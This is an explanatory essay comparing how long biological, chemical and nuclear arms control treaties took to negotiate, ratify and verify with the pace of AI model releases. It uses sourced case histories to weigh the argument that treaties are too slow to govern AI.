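# How Long Arms Control Treaties Take, Compared with the Pace of AI

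## What has to happen before a treaty restrains anyone

An arms control treaty is a legally binding agreement in which states limit how they make, hold or use a kind of weapon. States have concluded such treaties on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and some people now propose them for artificial intelligence (AI). A common reply, the speed objection, is that treaties take so long to bind anyone that AI will have advanced beyond them by then.

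The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force thirty years later, while the leading AI developers release new models every few months. This contrast lends weight to the objection, but one case proves little about treaties in general, and "how long a treaty takes" could mean several different things. Testing the objection requires choosing what to time, estimating how long each stage takes, measuring how fast AI moves, and then comparing the two. This section starts with the stages because a treaty can stall at any of them, and for different reasons.

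### From a mandate to a text

Talks usually begin with a negotiating mandate, a formal decision by states that the talks are to produce an agreement. The mandate often specifies the agreement's scope and legal form. The UN General Assembly can give a mandate by resolution, as can a standing negotiating body by its own decision, or a group of willing states can call a conference.

*Evolution of Treaties* (Bennett, 2025) draws on 21 interviews with negotiators, diplomats and other experts, many of whom described treaties as the product of long preparation. Government scientists had worked on ways to detect nuclear tests and check for chemical weapons well before negotiations began on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) or the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). Both treaties still needed a political opening, which came with the end of the Cold War for the CWC and with Bill Clinton's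 presidency for the CTBT. An opening can also close, as it did when the United States and the Soviet Union dropped their discussion of a ban on anti-satellite weapons after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan.

Even a mandate does not guarantee talks. The Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body where states negotiated the CTBT, agreed on a mandate for a treaty on fissile material, the uranium and plutonium needed for nuclear weapons. But it has been unable to set up the committee to carry the talks forward, according to *Conference on Disarmament*, a guide by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will.

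When negotiations do start, diplomats conduct them under instructions from their capitals, with technical advisers beside them. According to Bennett, small groups do most of the drafting, and the chair of the talks often assembles the final text. Ministries within one government may disagree, delegations may change, and states may hold up one provision to win something on an unrelated matter. Some positions are bluffs. Interviewees recalled that in the CWC talks, the American delegation declared itself open to on-site inspections because it expected the Soviet side to refuse, and had to reverse itself when the Soviets accepted. Technological change can also make proposals obsolete. States informally discussed several limits on space weapons that became obsolete as the civilian and military uses of satellites converged. The speed objection already applied there, decades before anyone raised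 it about AI.

The negotiating states then adopt the text, which settles its final wording. They do this by consensus or by a vote, and that choice has determined whether several treaties were adopted.

### The consensus rule

Under a consensus rule, any participating state can block a decision. Consensus differs slightly from unanimity, as Ebo and Prizeman (2026) explain in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*. A state that "joins consensus" need not agree with every line; it only refrains from objecting formally, and it can put its reservations on the record. States can therefore reach a decision despite some disagreements, if all of them want one.

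The Conference on Disarmament applies the consensus rule especially strictly. It has 65 member states, including the nuclear-weapon states, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Under its rules of procedure, it "shall conduct its work and adopt its decisions by consensus". The General Assembly prescribed this in 1978 and left the Conference to adopt its own rules, so the members must adopt those rules by consensus too, as UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, pointed out. A majority therefore cannot vote to remove the veto. The veto also applies to procedure. The Canadian Pugwash Group's *Does the Conference on Disarmament have a future?* traces the Conference's failure to agree on a programme of work directly to the consensus requirement. One member can thus stop negotiations before they begin, and Ebo and Prizeman add that other states with the same doubts can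 hide behind that member. The Conference has held no substantive negotiation since the CTBT.

States keep the consensus rule because arms control affects their security, and because a treaty may change little if the states that have the weapon reject it. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is the usual example. States negotiated it under rules that allowed voting and adopted it by 122 votes to 1, but no nuclear-weapon state took part.

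When one forum is blocked, supporters of a treaty can sometimes take it to another. After the Conference failed to agree on the CTBT, Australia took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by vote, with India voting against. Russia accepted this on the condition that it set no precedent. Supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty, which covers conventional weapons, later did much the same. Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus on that treaty, and the Assembly adopted it by 154 votes to 3. Such a vote cannot make the objectors join, and India has still not signed the CTBT.

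### From a text to an obligation

Adopting a treaty's text does not bind any state. States next sign the text, which formally expresses their support but usually does not yet bind them to its terms. A head of state, head of government or foreign minister can sign, as can anyone with written authority from one of them. Even so, signing obliges a state to refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, according to the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012).

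A state that has signed a treaty consents to be bound by ratifying it, usually after approval at home. In the United States, two thirds of the Senate must agree. The government must also deposit a formal document with the treaty's custodian, often the UN Secretary-General. States that did not sign can generally join later through a single act called accession. According to the United Nations, there is generally no deadline for ratifying, so a government can sign a treaty and leave it unratified indefinitely. The United States has not ratified the CTBT, though Bennett reports that it helps pay for the treaty's monitoring.

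A treaty enters into force on the date it becomes binding on the states that have ratified it. Negotiators write the condition for this into the text, and the conditions vary widely. The 1967 protocol on refugees needed only six states, while the CTBT needs all 44 states on a list of holders of nuclear technology. According to *Ending Nuclear Test Explosions*, from the CTBTO, the organisation preparing for the treaty, 178 states have ratified it, but nine on the list have not (China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States). The long wait in the opening example is therefore due more to this one clause than to a lack of support. With a less demanding condition, the treaty would have entered into force long ago, though without several of the states whose tests matter most.

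Some treaties reduce the delay through provisional application, in which states apply all or part of the treaty before it enters into force. But a state can usually stop applying it whenever it likes.

Once a treaty is binding, compliance still has to be verified through inspections, monitoring and data exchange. This requires funding an organisation, training its inspectors and installing its equipment, while governments pass laws and declare what they hold. Bennett's interviewees called verification perhaps the hardest single element to negotiate and put into practice. It is expensive and intrusive, and companies fear it will expose their trade secrets.

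These stages don't always happen in order, because states can build a treaty's verification system before the treaty takes effect. About 90 percent of the CTBT's 337 monitoring facilities already work, and they detected all of North Korea's declared tests. But inspectors may visit a suspected test site only after the treaty enters into force, according to the CTBTO.

The last step is revision, which matters more for a fast-moving technology than for a slow one. Parties usually amend a treaty by adopting new wording and then ratifying it, and under many treaties the change binds only the states that accept it. Parties also hold review conferences, regular meetings at which they assess how a treaty is working. There they can agree on how to read the existing text without reopening it, as the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) have done repeatedly. But the 2015 and 2022 review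 conferences of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) ended without an agreed substantive document, the second because Russia objected to language about Ukraine. Ebo and Prizeman observe that the rules allowed a vote, but that the parties have never adopted a decision that way because most think a divided outcome would carry little political weight.

### What the four main treaties forbid

Parties to the BWC agree never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons. The treaty text, as reprinted by the US National Academies, covers agents and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production" unless their type and quantity have a peaceful justification. Lawyers call this a general-purpose criterion because it defines the ban by hostile purpose instead of by a list of items, so the ban also covers later inventions. The BWC has no inspectors. A party that suspects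 a breach can ask the UN Security Council to investigate, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, but any permanent member can veto the request.

The CWC bans the development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use of chemical weapons, and its parties must also destroy any chemical weapons and weapons factories they have. Its inspectors come from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* describes two kinds of inspection. In routine inspections, inspectors check states' declarations about certain listed chemicals. Any party can also request a challenge inspection, in which inspectors may go to any site in another party's territory at very short notice, and the host may not refuse.

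The CTBT would ban every nuclear test explosion, military or civilian, with the monitoring network and the future inspections already described.

Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. The five states it recognises as nuclear powers promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament and not to pass their weapons on to others. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that the states without nuclear weapons do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, but they have no comparable mandate over the arsenals of the five nuclear powers.

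### AI models, training and release

An AI model is a computer program that gets its abilities from data rather than from rules written by its developers. Developers set up a process called training, which adjusts billions of numbers inside the program (its weights) until it performs well on a vast number of examples. Training the most capable models takes a large data centre full of specialised chips, which few companies can afford.

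Releasing a model is a separate decision from training it. A developer can keep a finished model for its own staff, offer it to the public through a website or paid service, or publish the weights for anyone to download. A company that runs the model as a service can still restrict or withdraw it, but nobody can recall the copies once the weights are public. The distinction between training and release matters for any treaty because training creates an ability that release then spreads. Rules on release alone would not cover what a company does with a model in-house, and rules on training would require some way of knowing what happens inside data centres.

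People in the field count AI progress in model generations. A generation is a developer's step from one major model to the next, usually marked by a new number, as when OpenAI followed GPT-3 with GPT-4. A new number normally involves new training with more computing power, better methods or both. The unit is loose because companies choose the numbers themselves and improve their models between numbered releases, and one step can be much bigger than another.

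AI affects the weapons covered by the four treaties in different ways. In biology, the fear is that a model could guide someone through laboratory work that used to require years of training, or help design a more dangerous pathogen. In chemistry, software that helps drug companies avoid toxic molecules can also search for them. Nuclear weapons need fissile material, which software cannot supply, so the concern is more about AI in early warning and command, where an error or a rushed decision could start a war. These overlaps make the four treaties natural comparisons for an AI treaty, but some are closer than others. Bennett found that treaties fare worse when a weapon's technology also has civilian uses, because outsiders cannot easily tell what its owner intends. Instruments can detect radiation from nuclear material, but a laboratory, chemical plant or data centre can look the same whatever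 its purpose, so the BWC and the CWC are probably better guides to an AI treaty than the two nuclear treaties.

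## Choosing when the clock starts and stops: the Biological Weapons Convention

People can cite the BWC as an example of a fast treaty or a slow one, depending on which events they choose as the start and end. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts only four months after the Soviet side agreed to a separate treaty on biological weapons. But more than fifty years after the treaty entered into force, its parties are still arguing about how to check compliance. Anyone who wants to know how long a treaty takes has to choose a start and an end first, and explain the choice.

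### Four starts and four finishes

The earliest plausible start is 6 August 1968, when Britain submitted a working paper to the disarmament conference in Geneva, a forerunner of today's Conference on Disarmament. Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons before chemical weapons, and submitted a draft treaty on 10 July 1969. On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons for the United States without waiting for a treaty. The Soviet Union had wanted one treaty to cover both kinds of weapon but dropped that demand on 30 March 1971.

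Several end points are also plausible. The UN General Assembly commended the text in December 1971, the treaty opened for signature the next spring, and it entered into force in 1975. Parties then had nine months to destroy their stocks or convert them to peaceful use. The table gives the years from each start to each end point. Its dates come from Tuzmukhamedov's legal history, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological...*, published by the United Nations, and from the U.S. Department of State's history of the same title.

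| Clock starts | Assembly commends text (16 Dec 1971) | Opens for signature (10 Apr 1972) | Enters into force (26 Mar 1975) | Deadline for destroying stocks (26 Dec 1975) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British working paper (6 Aug 1968) | 3.4 | 3.7 | 6.6 | 7.4 |
| British draft treaty (10 July 1969) | 2.4 | 2.8 | 5.7 | 6.5 |
| US renunciation (25 Nov 1969) | 2.1 | 2.4 | 5.3 | 6.1 |
| Soviet acceptance of a separate treaty (30 Mar 1971) | 0.7 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 4.7 |

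The longest of these sixteen answers is about ten times the shortest, and an earlier start date would widen the range. In December 1966 the General Assembly noted that the Geneva conference had the task of seeking an agreement to end the development and production of chemical and biological weapons. This is the closest thing to a negotiating mandate in the early record, and counting from it gives 8.3 years to entry into force. UNODA describes the treaty as negotiated from 1969 until 1971, which corresponds to the 2.4 years in the table. That is a fair measure of how long diplomats took to agree on the text, but the treaty did not bind anyone until 1975.

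Almost three years passed between signature and entry into force, longer than the time from the British draft to the commended text. Much of this delay had little to do with biological weapons. The treaty needed 22 ratifications, including the American one. Nixon sent it to the Senate in August 1972, but the Foreign Relations Committee held it back until senators settled a separate dispute over herbicides and riot-control agents. That dispute concerned the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war and which the United States had never ratified. President Gerald Ford's administration pressed the matter in late 1974, and the Senate approved both agreements unanimously six days after the committee heard the government's testimony.

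### What broke the deadlock

From 1969 to 1971 the main obstacle was disagreement over whether the treaty should also cover chemical weapons. In September 1969 the Soviet Union and its allies answered the British draft with one that banned both chemical and biological weapons. They argued that the Geneva Protocol had treated the two together, and that a treaty on biological weapons alone might intensify the chemical arms race. Many non-aligned states also leaned towards a single treaty.

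The United States took the British side. Armies had used chemical weapons in modern war, and many states kept them to deter others from using them. The American delegation argued that such states would not give up their chemical weapons without reliable assurance that others had done the same. It said that biological weapons presented fewer difficulties, so an agreement on them should not wait.

Nixon's renunciation presumably made this position more credible, since the United States was giving up weapons it already had. Canada, Sweden and Britain then declared that they had no biological weapons and did not intend to make any. But delegates in Geneva and the General Assembly debated the question throughout 1970 and still did not agree.

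Moscow changed its position on 30 March 1971, when the Soviet delegation submitted a draft limited to biological weapons and toxins (poisons that living things produce). The same day, White House aide Michael Guhin told Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, that the shift apparently rested in part on an assumption that the United States would soon ratify the Geneva Protocol (*Memorandum From Michael Guhin of the National Security Council Staff*). The Soviet ambassador had hinted at such a link earlier. The memo gives an American official's immediate interpretation, so it is only indirect evidence of Soviet motives. If Guhin was right, Moscow waited nearly four years for the ratification it had expected soon, because Ford did not sign it until January 1975.

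Once the two superpowers agreed on scope, the drafting went fast. Their representatives jointly chaired the conference and had already produced an agreed text for the NPT in the same way. They submitted identical drafts on 5 August 1971. More meetings or more diplomats would probably not have brought that date forward much, because the delay came from waiting for a political decision in one capital. An average negotiating time obscures this because it combines that long wait, which could have ended sooner or never, with a short period of drafting.

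### What the quick text left out

Negotiators reached agreement quickly in 1971 partly because they left out difficult matters. They left out chemical weapons except for a promise to keep negotiating about them in good faith, and the CWC followed more than twenty years later.

Britain also lost two provisions of its own draft. According to Hansard (1971), a British minister told Parliament in November 1971 that the British version had expressly banned the use of biological weapons and set up a procedure, involving the UN Secretary-General, for complaints that a state had used them. The final text stemmed from the Soviet draft and contained neither provision. Britain at first refused to sponsor the draft, according to a *Financial Times* headline of 6 August 1971 listed in CBW Events' *UK and the Biological Weapons Convention negotiations*. The United Nations' *Draft Convention on the Prohibition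 of Bacteriological Weapons* (1971) shows that by 28 September Britain was one of twelve sponsors of a joint version. The minister called the result the best available compromise and warned that reopening the wording could put the whole treaty at risk.

The parties later closed one of these gaps without amending the treaty. At the 1996 review conference and two later ones, they declared that any use of biological weapons would in effect violate the treaty's first article. A treaty negotiated in a hurry can therefore be improved later, provided all the parties want that.

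The lack of verification has been much harder to fix. Tuzmukhamedov contrasts the BWC with other agreements of the same years. The NPT had inspectors, the treaty that banned nuclear weapons from Latin America set up its own agency, and the American and Soviet agreements on strategic nuclear weapons relied on satellites, radar and seismic instruments. BWC parties could only consult each other or turn to the Security Council. France abstained when the General Assembly voted on the text, partly because it considered the international controls inadequate.

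A BWC with inspectors would probably have taken many more years to negotiate, if states had concluded it at all. In the later CWC talks, American negotiators still expected the Soviet side to refuse on-site inspections. Even the British complaints procedure dealt with use, so it would have done little to uncover a secret stockpile.

Although the Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three official custodians, it ran a large secret biological weapons programme long after 1975, when the treaty took effect and the clock formally stopped. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia acknowledged the programme in 1992, seventeen years after that date.

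### The protocol that never arrived

The parties first tried to make up for the missing inspections by sharing information voluntarily. In 1986 they agreed to exchange data each year on matters such as their research centres and laboratories. The commitment was political, but not legally binding.

In September 1991, as the Cold War was ending, they went further and set up a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study the scientific and technical aspects of possible verification measures. The group met four times in 1992 and 1993 and submitted a consensus report. Dando and Whitby (2025), drawing on their own experience in civil society groups trying to strengthen the treaty, recount that a majority of the parties then called a special conference, which met in September 1994 and agreed on a mandate for further negotiation. The mandate called for a new body, the Ad Hoc Group, to draft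 a legally binding instrument. The group began substantive work in 1995.

According to *Efforts to Strengthen the BTWC with a Legally Binding Protocol* (Mathews, 2022), the talks stopped in August 2001 without an agreed protocol. The immediate cause was American opposition. In July the US negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the group chair's draft, arguing that it would not help anyone tell whether a state was complying, and that it would endanger confidential business information and work on defences against biological weapons. Supporters of the draft thought that imperfect checks would still make cheating riskier. They disagreed partly because it is hard to tell a vaccine plant from a weapons plant by looking at it. The group worked by consensus, so it could not go on without the United States.

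Some parties tried and failed to restart the negotiations, notably at the 2011 review conference. Meanwhile, the parties settled for more modest steps, including a small support office and regular meetings of experts between review conferences.

The Ad Hoc Group's negotiations collapsed almost seven years after it received its mandate. Recording the case as "seven years" in a list of treaty durations would count a failed negotiation as a completed one, but leaving it out would make negotiation look faster than it is. Statisticians call such a case censored, meaning that the observation ended before the event of interest happened. An accurate entry would be "no protocol after almost seven years". If the aim is a working verification system for the BWC, more than 35 years have now passed since the experts' study of 1991 without one.

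### The Working Group

The parties returned to the subject in December 2022, when their ninth review conference set up a Working Group to propose ways of strengthening the treaty. The group's seven topics included compliance and verification. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the conference, later said the conference's main achievement was breaking a 21-year-old deadlock.

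The conference encouraged the group to finish before the end of 2025 if it could. CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) describes a failed plan to adopt two of the less disputed measures early: a body to advise on new science and a system for helping countries with peaceful biology. During 2024 many delegations wanted to hold a special conference the following year to adopt them. Near the end of the December 2024 session, Russia put forward its own interpretation of the group's mandate, which the plan's supporters did not share. This stopped the plan, because by past practice such a conference could reach an outcome only by consensus. The December 2025 session also closed without a final report, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting of States* (2025), and the group brought one of the two weeks it had planned for August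 2026 forward to February.

Richard Guthrie's first-hand report for CBW Events, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), gives the fullest account of where the talks stood last summer. The group had already spent 50 working days on substance and two on administration before the session opened on 17 August. Ten days remained, five in August and five in December. The chair, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, began by citing reports that AI had designed viruses not previously seen in nature, and warned that a gap might emerge between such capabilities and states' ability to govern them.

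On 18 August, Meyer announced that delegations had formally agreed on 90.6 percent of the draft report. At the end of the week, the treaty's support office put the figure at 93.5 percent, but its count included passages that delegations had accepted only in informal talks, so the difference between the two figures does not measure progress over the week. Informal agreement had also proved unreliable. On the opening day, delegations refused to confirm several paragraphs they had already accepted in private consultations, which visibly frustrated Meyer. Even the formally agreed text is provisional, because no state has to keep to it unless the group adopts the whole report.

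The remaining share of the text is small but includes some of the hardest disputes. The oldest is about trade. Some importing countries want to be able to challenge refusals to sell them biological equipment and materials, while exporters want to decide for themselves whether a sale might help someone make a weapon. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes this dispute as still deeply contested after the August session. Delegations also disagreed about whether an assistance fund could take money from donors that are not parties to the treaty, such as the European Union. The United States objected, for reasons Guthrie found unclear. Other open points were whether the new bodies would need consensus to act, what role the parties' annual meeting would have, and whether future verification arrangements could be legally binding.

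As in the Senate's argument over herbicides, states hold up one matter because of another, and most of these quarrels are not about inspections. A forecast based only on how hard verification is would miss this source of delay.

The group's final session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026 and is due to end on 11 December. On the first day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to reach consensus that week, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. The group's report would then go to the tenth review conference in 2027, whose dates the parties still have to set. Guthrie noted in August that negotiators often make their final compromises only when time has almost run out, but that talks have also failed because too much was left to the last few days. Bencini warned that without agreement the whole process could implode and send the parties back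 to where they were in 2021. Some individual delegates were already wondering whether to take the work to another forum, and the Geneva Protocol was an obvious candidate.

Even if the negotiations succeed, the draft provides for another working group on verification, open to all parties, rather than inspections. Delegates spent part of August negotiating what that group may discuss. Meyer wants the 2027 conference to put other parts of the package into effect at once, because otherwise they might have to wait for the following review conference in 2032.

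The Working Group's calendar also shows that the number of years a negotiation takes is a poor measure of effort. By the end of the December session, the group will have had 60 working days on substance in four years, or twelve ordinary working weeks. Delegates also held many informal consultations, but the group was not in session for most of the period. States in a hurry could meet far more often, although some delegations have only one person available most of the time. More meetings also might not settle the argument over exports, which has gone on for decades, through many more than 60 days of meetings. Still, the pace depends partly on how often states choose to meet.

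### Matching the endpoints to the danger

When the Biological Weapons Convention is used to estimate how long an AI treaty would take, the clock should start at the stage AI has reached now. There are many proposals for AI, but the leading powers have not agreed on what a treaty would cover. That is much closer to the position of biological weapons in 1968 or 1969 than in April 1971, when only the drafting remained. Using the four months of superpower drafting as a precedent for AI assumes that the hardest part, agreeing on what to cover, is already done.

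A workable rule is to stop the clock at the event that would reduce the danger in question. The danger has to be named first, because the rule gives the BWC a different finish date for each one. If the worry in 1968 was that the United States would use its own biological weapons, most of the relief came with Nixon's decision, about sixteen months after the British working paper and before any treaty existed. If the worry was that more and more states would openly build such weapons, entry into force in 1975 is a reasonable finish. Guthrie credits the treaty with a major part in preventing the wide spread that many commentators had feared, though nobody can know how many states would have armed themselves without it. If the worry was that a government would sign and then cheat, the clock is still running after 58 years, because signature and ratification did not stop the Soviet programme.

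The same rule applies to AI. If the danger is that a company will publish the weights of a model that could help someone make a pathogen, the clock stops when governments make the companies able to train such models withhold the weights. A few governments could do this under their own laws while a treaty is still awaiting ratification. If the danger is that a state will secretly train a system it has promised not to build, the clock runs until other states can check what is happening inside its data centres.

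## Estimating negotiation time from slow and fast cases

Both sides of the debate over whether treaties are too slow for AI choose convenient cases and, as with the BWC, convenient start dates. Those who think treaties are too slow tend to cite the CTBT or the CWC, while those who disagree can cite the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which three governments settled in less than two weeks.

The table therefore gives each agreement two start dates. The early date marks the first organised effort by states or campaigners, and the late date marks a draft, a deadline or a final round of talks. Both periods end on the date negotiators settled the text.

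| Agreement | Early start | Late start | Text settled | Years from early start | Years from late start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWC | Geneva working group (Mar 1980) | US draft (Apr 1984) | Sept 1992 | 12.5 | 8.4 |
| CTBT | Indian proposal (Apr 1954) | Formal talks (Jan 1994) | Sept 1996 | 42.4 | 2.6 |
| NPT | Irish resolution at the UN (Dec 1961) | US draft (Aug 1965) | June 1968 | 6.5 | 2.8 |
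| Autonomous weapons | Decision to hold talks (Nov 2013) | Formal expert group (Nov 2017) | None by Nov 2026 | 13.0 so far | 9.0 so far |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Three-power talks (Oct 1958) | Moscow talks (July 1963) | July 1963 | 4.7 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear accident conventions | First guidelines (Jan 1984) | Chernobyl (Apr 1986) | Sept 1986 | 2.7 | 0.4 |
| Landmine treaty | Campaign founded (Oct 1992) | Canadian deadline (Oct 1996) | Sept 1997 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
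| Cluster munition treaty | Campaign founded (Nov 2003) | Oslo declaration (Feb 2007) | May 2008 | 4.5 | 1.3 |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Study committee (Dec 2019) | Mandate (June 2022) | May 2024 | 4.4 | 1.9 |

The last five agreements took between ten days and two years from the late start, which is why people call them fast, but four of the five took between four and five years from the early start. The NPT and the CTBT, which have a reputation for slowness, each took less than three years from the late start. Much of the gap between slow and fast treaties therefore comes from the choice of start date. The early dates are judgment calls, and the landmine count could reasonably begin in 1980, when states agreed to the first weak rules on mines. But the CWC and the autonomous weapons talks are slow by either count.

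### Two test bans

India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, proposed an end to all nuclear tests in 1954. By then the nuclear powers had set off more than 50 explosions, and fallout had begun to alarm the public, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *History of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)*. The Soviet Union at first tied a test ban to wider disarmament, according to ADST (2016), an American association that collects diplomats' recollections. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union began formal talks on a complete ban in October 1958.

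The test ban talks got stuck on inspections. Each side could detect open-air tests from its own territory but could not always tell a small underground test from an earthquake. The Americans and the British therefore wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. By early 1963 Washington was asking for seven inspections a year, and Moscow was offering two or three.

In August 1962 the United States and Britain had already proposed a way around the problem, a draft treaty that left out underground tests, but the Soviet Union rejected it. The Cuban missile crisis two months later made both sides keener to reach an agreement. According to the Arms Control Association, an American research group, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to receive senior Western envoys. On 2 July 1963 he withdrew his offer of inspections and said that a limited ban was feasible because it would not require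 inspections.

The envoys met in Moscow on 15 July and agreed on a treaty on 25 July, but published figures for the length of the negotiations differ. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* gives 12 days, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation gives 10. Delcoigne, writing in the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) bulletin for the treaty's tenth anniversary, refers to 17 years of negotiations, which would put the start in 1946. Ten days fits the dates of the last round, but the negotiators already had a draft almost a year old and had just dropped the item that had divided them for five years.

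The treaty reduced fallout but left out underground tests. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified American documents, concludes that the treaty helped the superpowers develop their arsenals by making underground testing routine. They went on to carry out more tests underground than they had in the open air. The historian Richard Rhodes, whom the Nuclear Museum quotes, gives the treaty some credit for slowing the spread of nuclear weapons, because underground tests cost much more. France and China never signed, according to the Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*.

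The three powers tried again for a complete ban from 1977 to 1980 and failed. By the time the Conference on Disarmament opened formal talks in January 1994, Russia, the United States and France had stopped testing, at least for the time being, and a group of scientific experts had been working on detection since 1976. States without nuclear weapons had long pressed for a test ban as an interim step towards the disarmament that the NPT promised them (United Nations, 2009). In 1995 the NPT's parties extended that treaty indefinitely and called for a test ban by the end of 1996.

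The remaining disputes were serious. Several nuclear powers wanted to permit very small explosions until France and the United States dropped the idea in August 1995, and China insisted on an exemption for peaceful explosions until June 1996. India was still objecting at the end, so supporters bypassed it by taking the text to the General Assembly. The CTBT's 2.6 years are thus a fair estimate for a treaty whose technical groundwork is done and whose main parties have already stopped the activity, but AI developers have not stopped anything comparable.

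### Waiting for the superpowers

As with the BWC, negotiators of the NPT argued for a long time about one political question, then drafted the treaty quickly once the superpowers had settled it. Ireland had pressed for a ban on spreading nuclear weapons at the United Nations since 1958. China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, made the issue more urgent, and the United States and the Soviet Union each submitted a draft treaty in 1965.

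The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about West Germany while negotiating the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States was considering a nuclear fleet that several NATO allies, including West Germany, would own and crew together, and the Soviet Union wanted the treaty to rule it out. The Americans let the plan lapse, and by the end of 1966 the two sides had largely agreed on how to word the ban on transferring nuclear weapons. In August 1967 they submitted identical drafts with the article on inspections left blank, because Western European states wanted to keep their own nuclear inspectorate. The superpowers added that article in January 1968. Non-nuclear states won stronger promises on peaceful nuclear technology and disarmament that spring, and the UN General Assembly commended the treaty in June.

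The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty required intrusive inspections but took less than three years to negotiate, partly because the United States and the Soviet Union, which wrote most of the text, were not subject to those inspections. They could also rely on the IAEA, which already had inspectors. France and China did not join until 1992, and India, which later built nuclear weapons, has never joined.

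The CWC's negotiators had neither advantage. The treaty required the superpowers to destroy weapons they owned and to open their territory to inspectors, and there was no international agency for inspecting chemical plants. The Geneva conference set up a working group in March 1980, but for the first few years its members let it do little more than define the issues. In April 1984 Vice President George Bush presented an American draft under which inspectors could demand access to any relevant government site at short notice. The Soviet Union accepted the principle of such inspections in August 1987.

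That breakthrough came seven years into the talks, which then took another five years to finish. Negotiators had to decide which chemicals to list, how inspectors would enter private factories without exposing trade secrets, and how much of a sensitive site a host could hide from them. They consulted chemical companies, which the treaty would affect. The United States also wanted to keep a small stockpile until every state with chemical weapons had joined, and dropped that demand only in May 1991. A German chair, Adolf von Wagner, then put together a compromise text, which the conference approved in September 1992.

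The five years from 1987 to 1992 may be the most useful figure in the set for AI. About forty governments took those five years to write inspection rules for a civilian industry, after the two main powers had accepted inspections in principle. An AI treaty with inspections of data centres would require the same kind of work. The governments could have finished sooner, since the Cold War was ending and they had other things to attend to.

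### Five months after Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government said nothing in public until 28 April, after a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. On 26 September, five months after the accident, a special session of the IAEA's general conference adopted two conventions. One requires a state to notify others quickly of a nuclear accident whose fallout may cross a border, and the other sets out how states can ask for and give help.

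Government experts drafted both in four weeks that summer, which was possible because the IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on emergency assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents in 1985. Much of the work was turning these into treaty language. The Soviet Union, which had the most reason to be embarrassed, supported the idea from May, and the main nuclear powers all signed.

The obligations were light. States did not have to accept inspections or change how they built or ran reactors. The duty to notify does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, which states may report voluntarily.

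States agreed on a treaty on warnings within five months of the accident, but they didn't adopt one on reactor safety itself, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, until June 1994, eight years after the accident. That convention relies mainly on governments reviewing each other's reports. After a serious AI accident, states might likewise agree quickly to report incidents but slowly, if at all, to limit what companies build.

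### Leaving the objectors behind

The landmine and cluster munition treaties both began with failures in the same forum, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons. Its parties decide by consensus. In May 1996 they tightened the rules on landmines but did not ban them. That October Canada hosted a meeting of states that wanted a ban. At the end, the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised the other delegations by inviting them back to sign a treaty before the end of 1997.

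Austria supplied a draft, and the final conference opened in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States arrived late and asked for exceptions, including one for its mines in Korea. Most other countries refused, and the Americans withdrew their proposals. The conference adopted the treaty the next day, less than a year after Axworthy's invitation.

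Norway repeated the method with cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area. Their heavy use in southern Lebanon in 2006 had increased pressure for a ban, and the CCW had again failed to agree on one. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues) singles out four features of the process Norway began in 2007. States had to commit to a shared goal before talks started, they had a two-year deadline, they could decide by vote, and campaign groups took part alongside governments. Negotiators finished the text in fifteen months.

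The CCW meanwhile continued its own talks on cluster munitions, which makes this case the closest to an experiment of any in the set. The talks ended in November 2011 without a protocol. The United States, Russia and China were willing to work with the final draft, but about fifty states rejected it as too weak, since most of them had already accepted a full ban. The consensus rule can therefore work against the major powers too.

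The United States, Russia and China have not joined either the landmine treaty or the cluster munition treaty. Wan and colleagues count 111 signatories to the cluster munition treaty and argue that it has made using these weapons damaging to a state's reputation, though Russia and Ukraine have both used them openly. A major power's absence can also weaken commitment among the states that did join. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have left the landmine treaty since 2025, all citing the threat from Russia. A few companies in the United States and China train most of the leading AI models, so an AI treaty without both countries would leave out most of the activity it was meant to restrain.

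### Thirteen years on autonomous weapons

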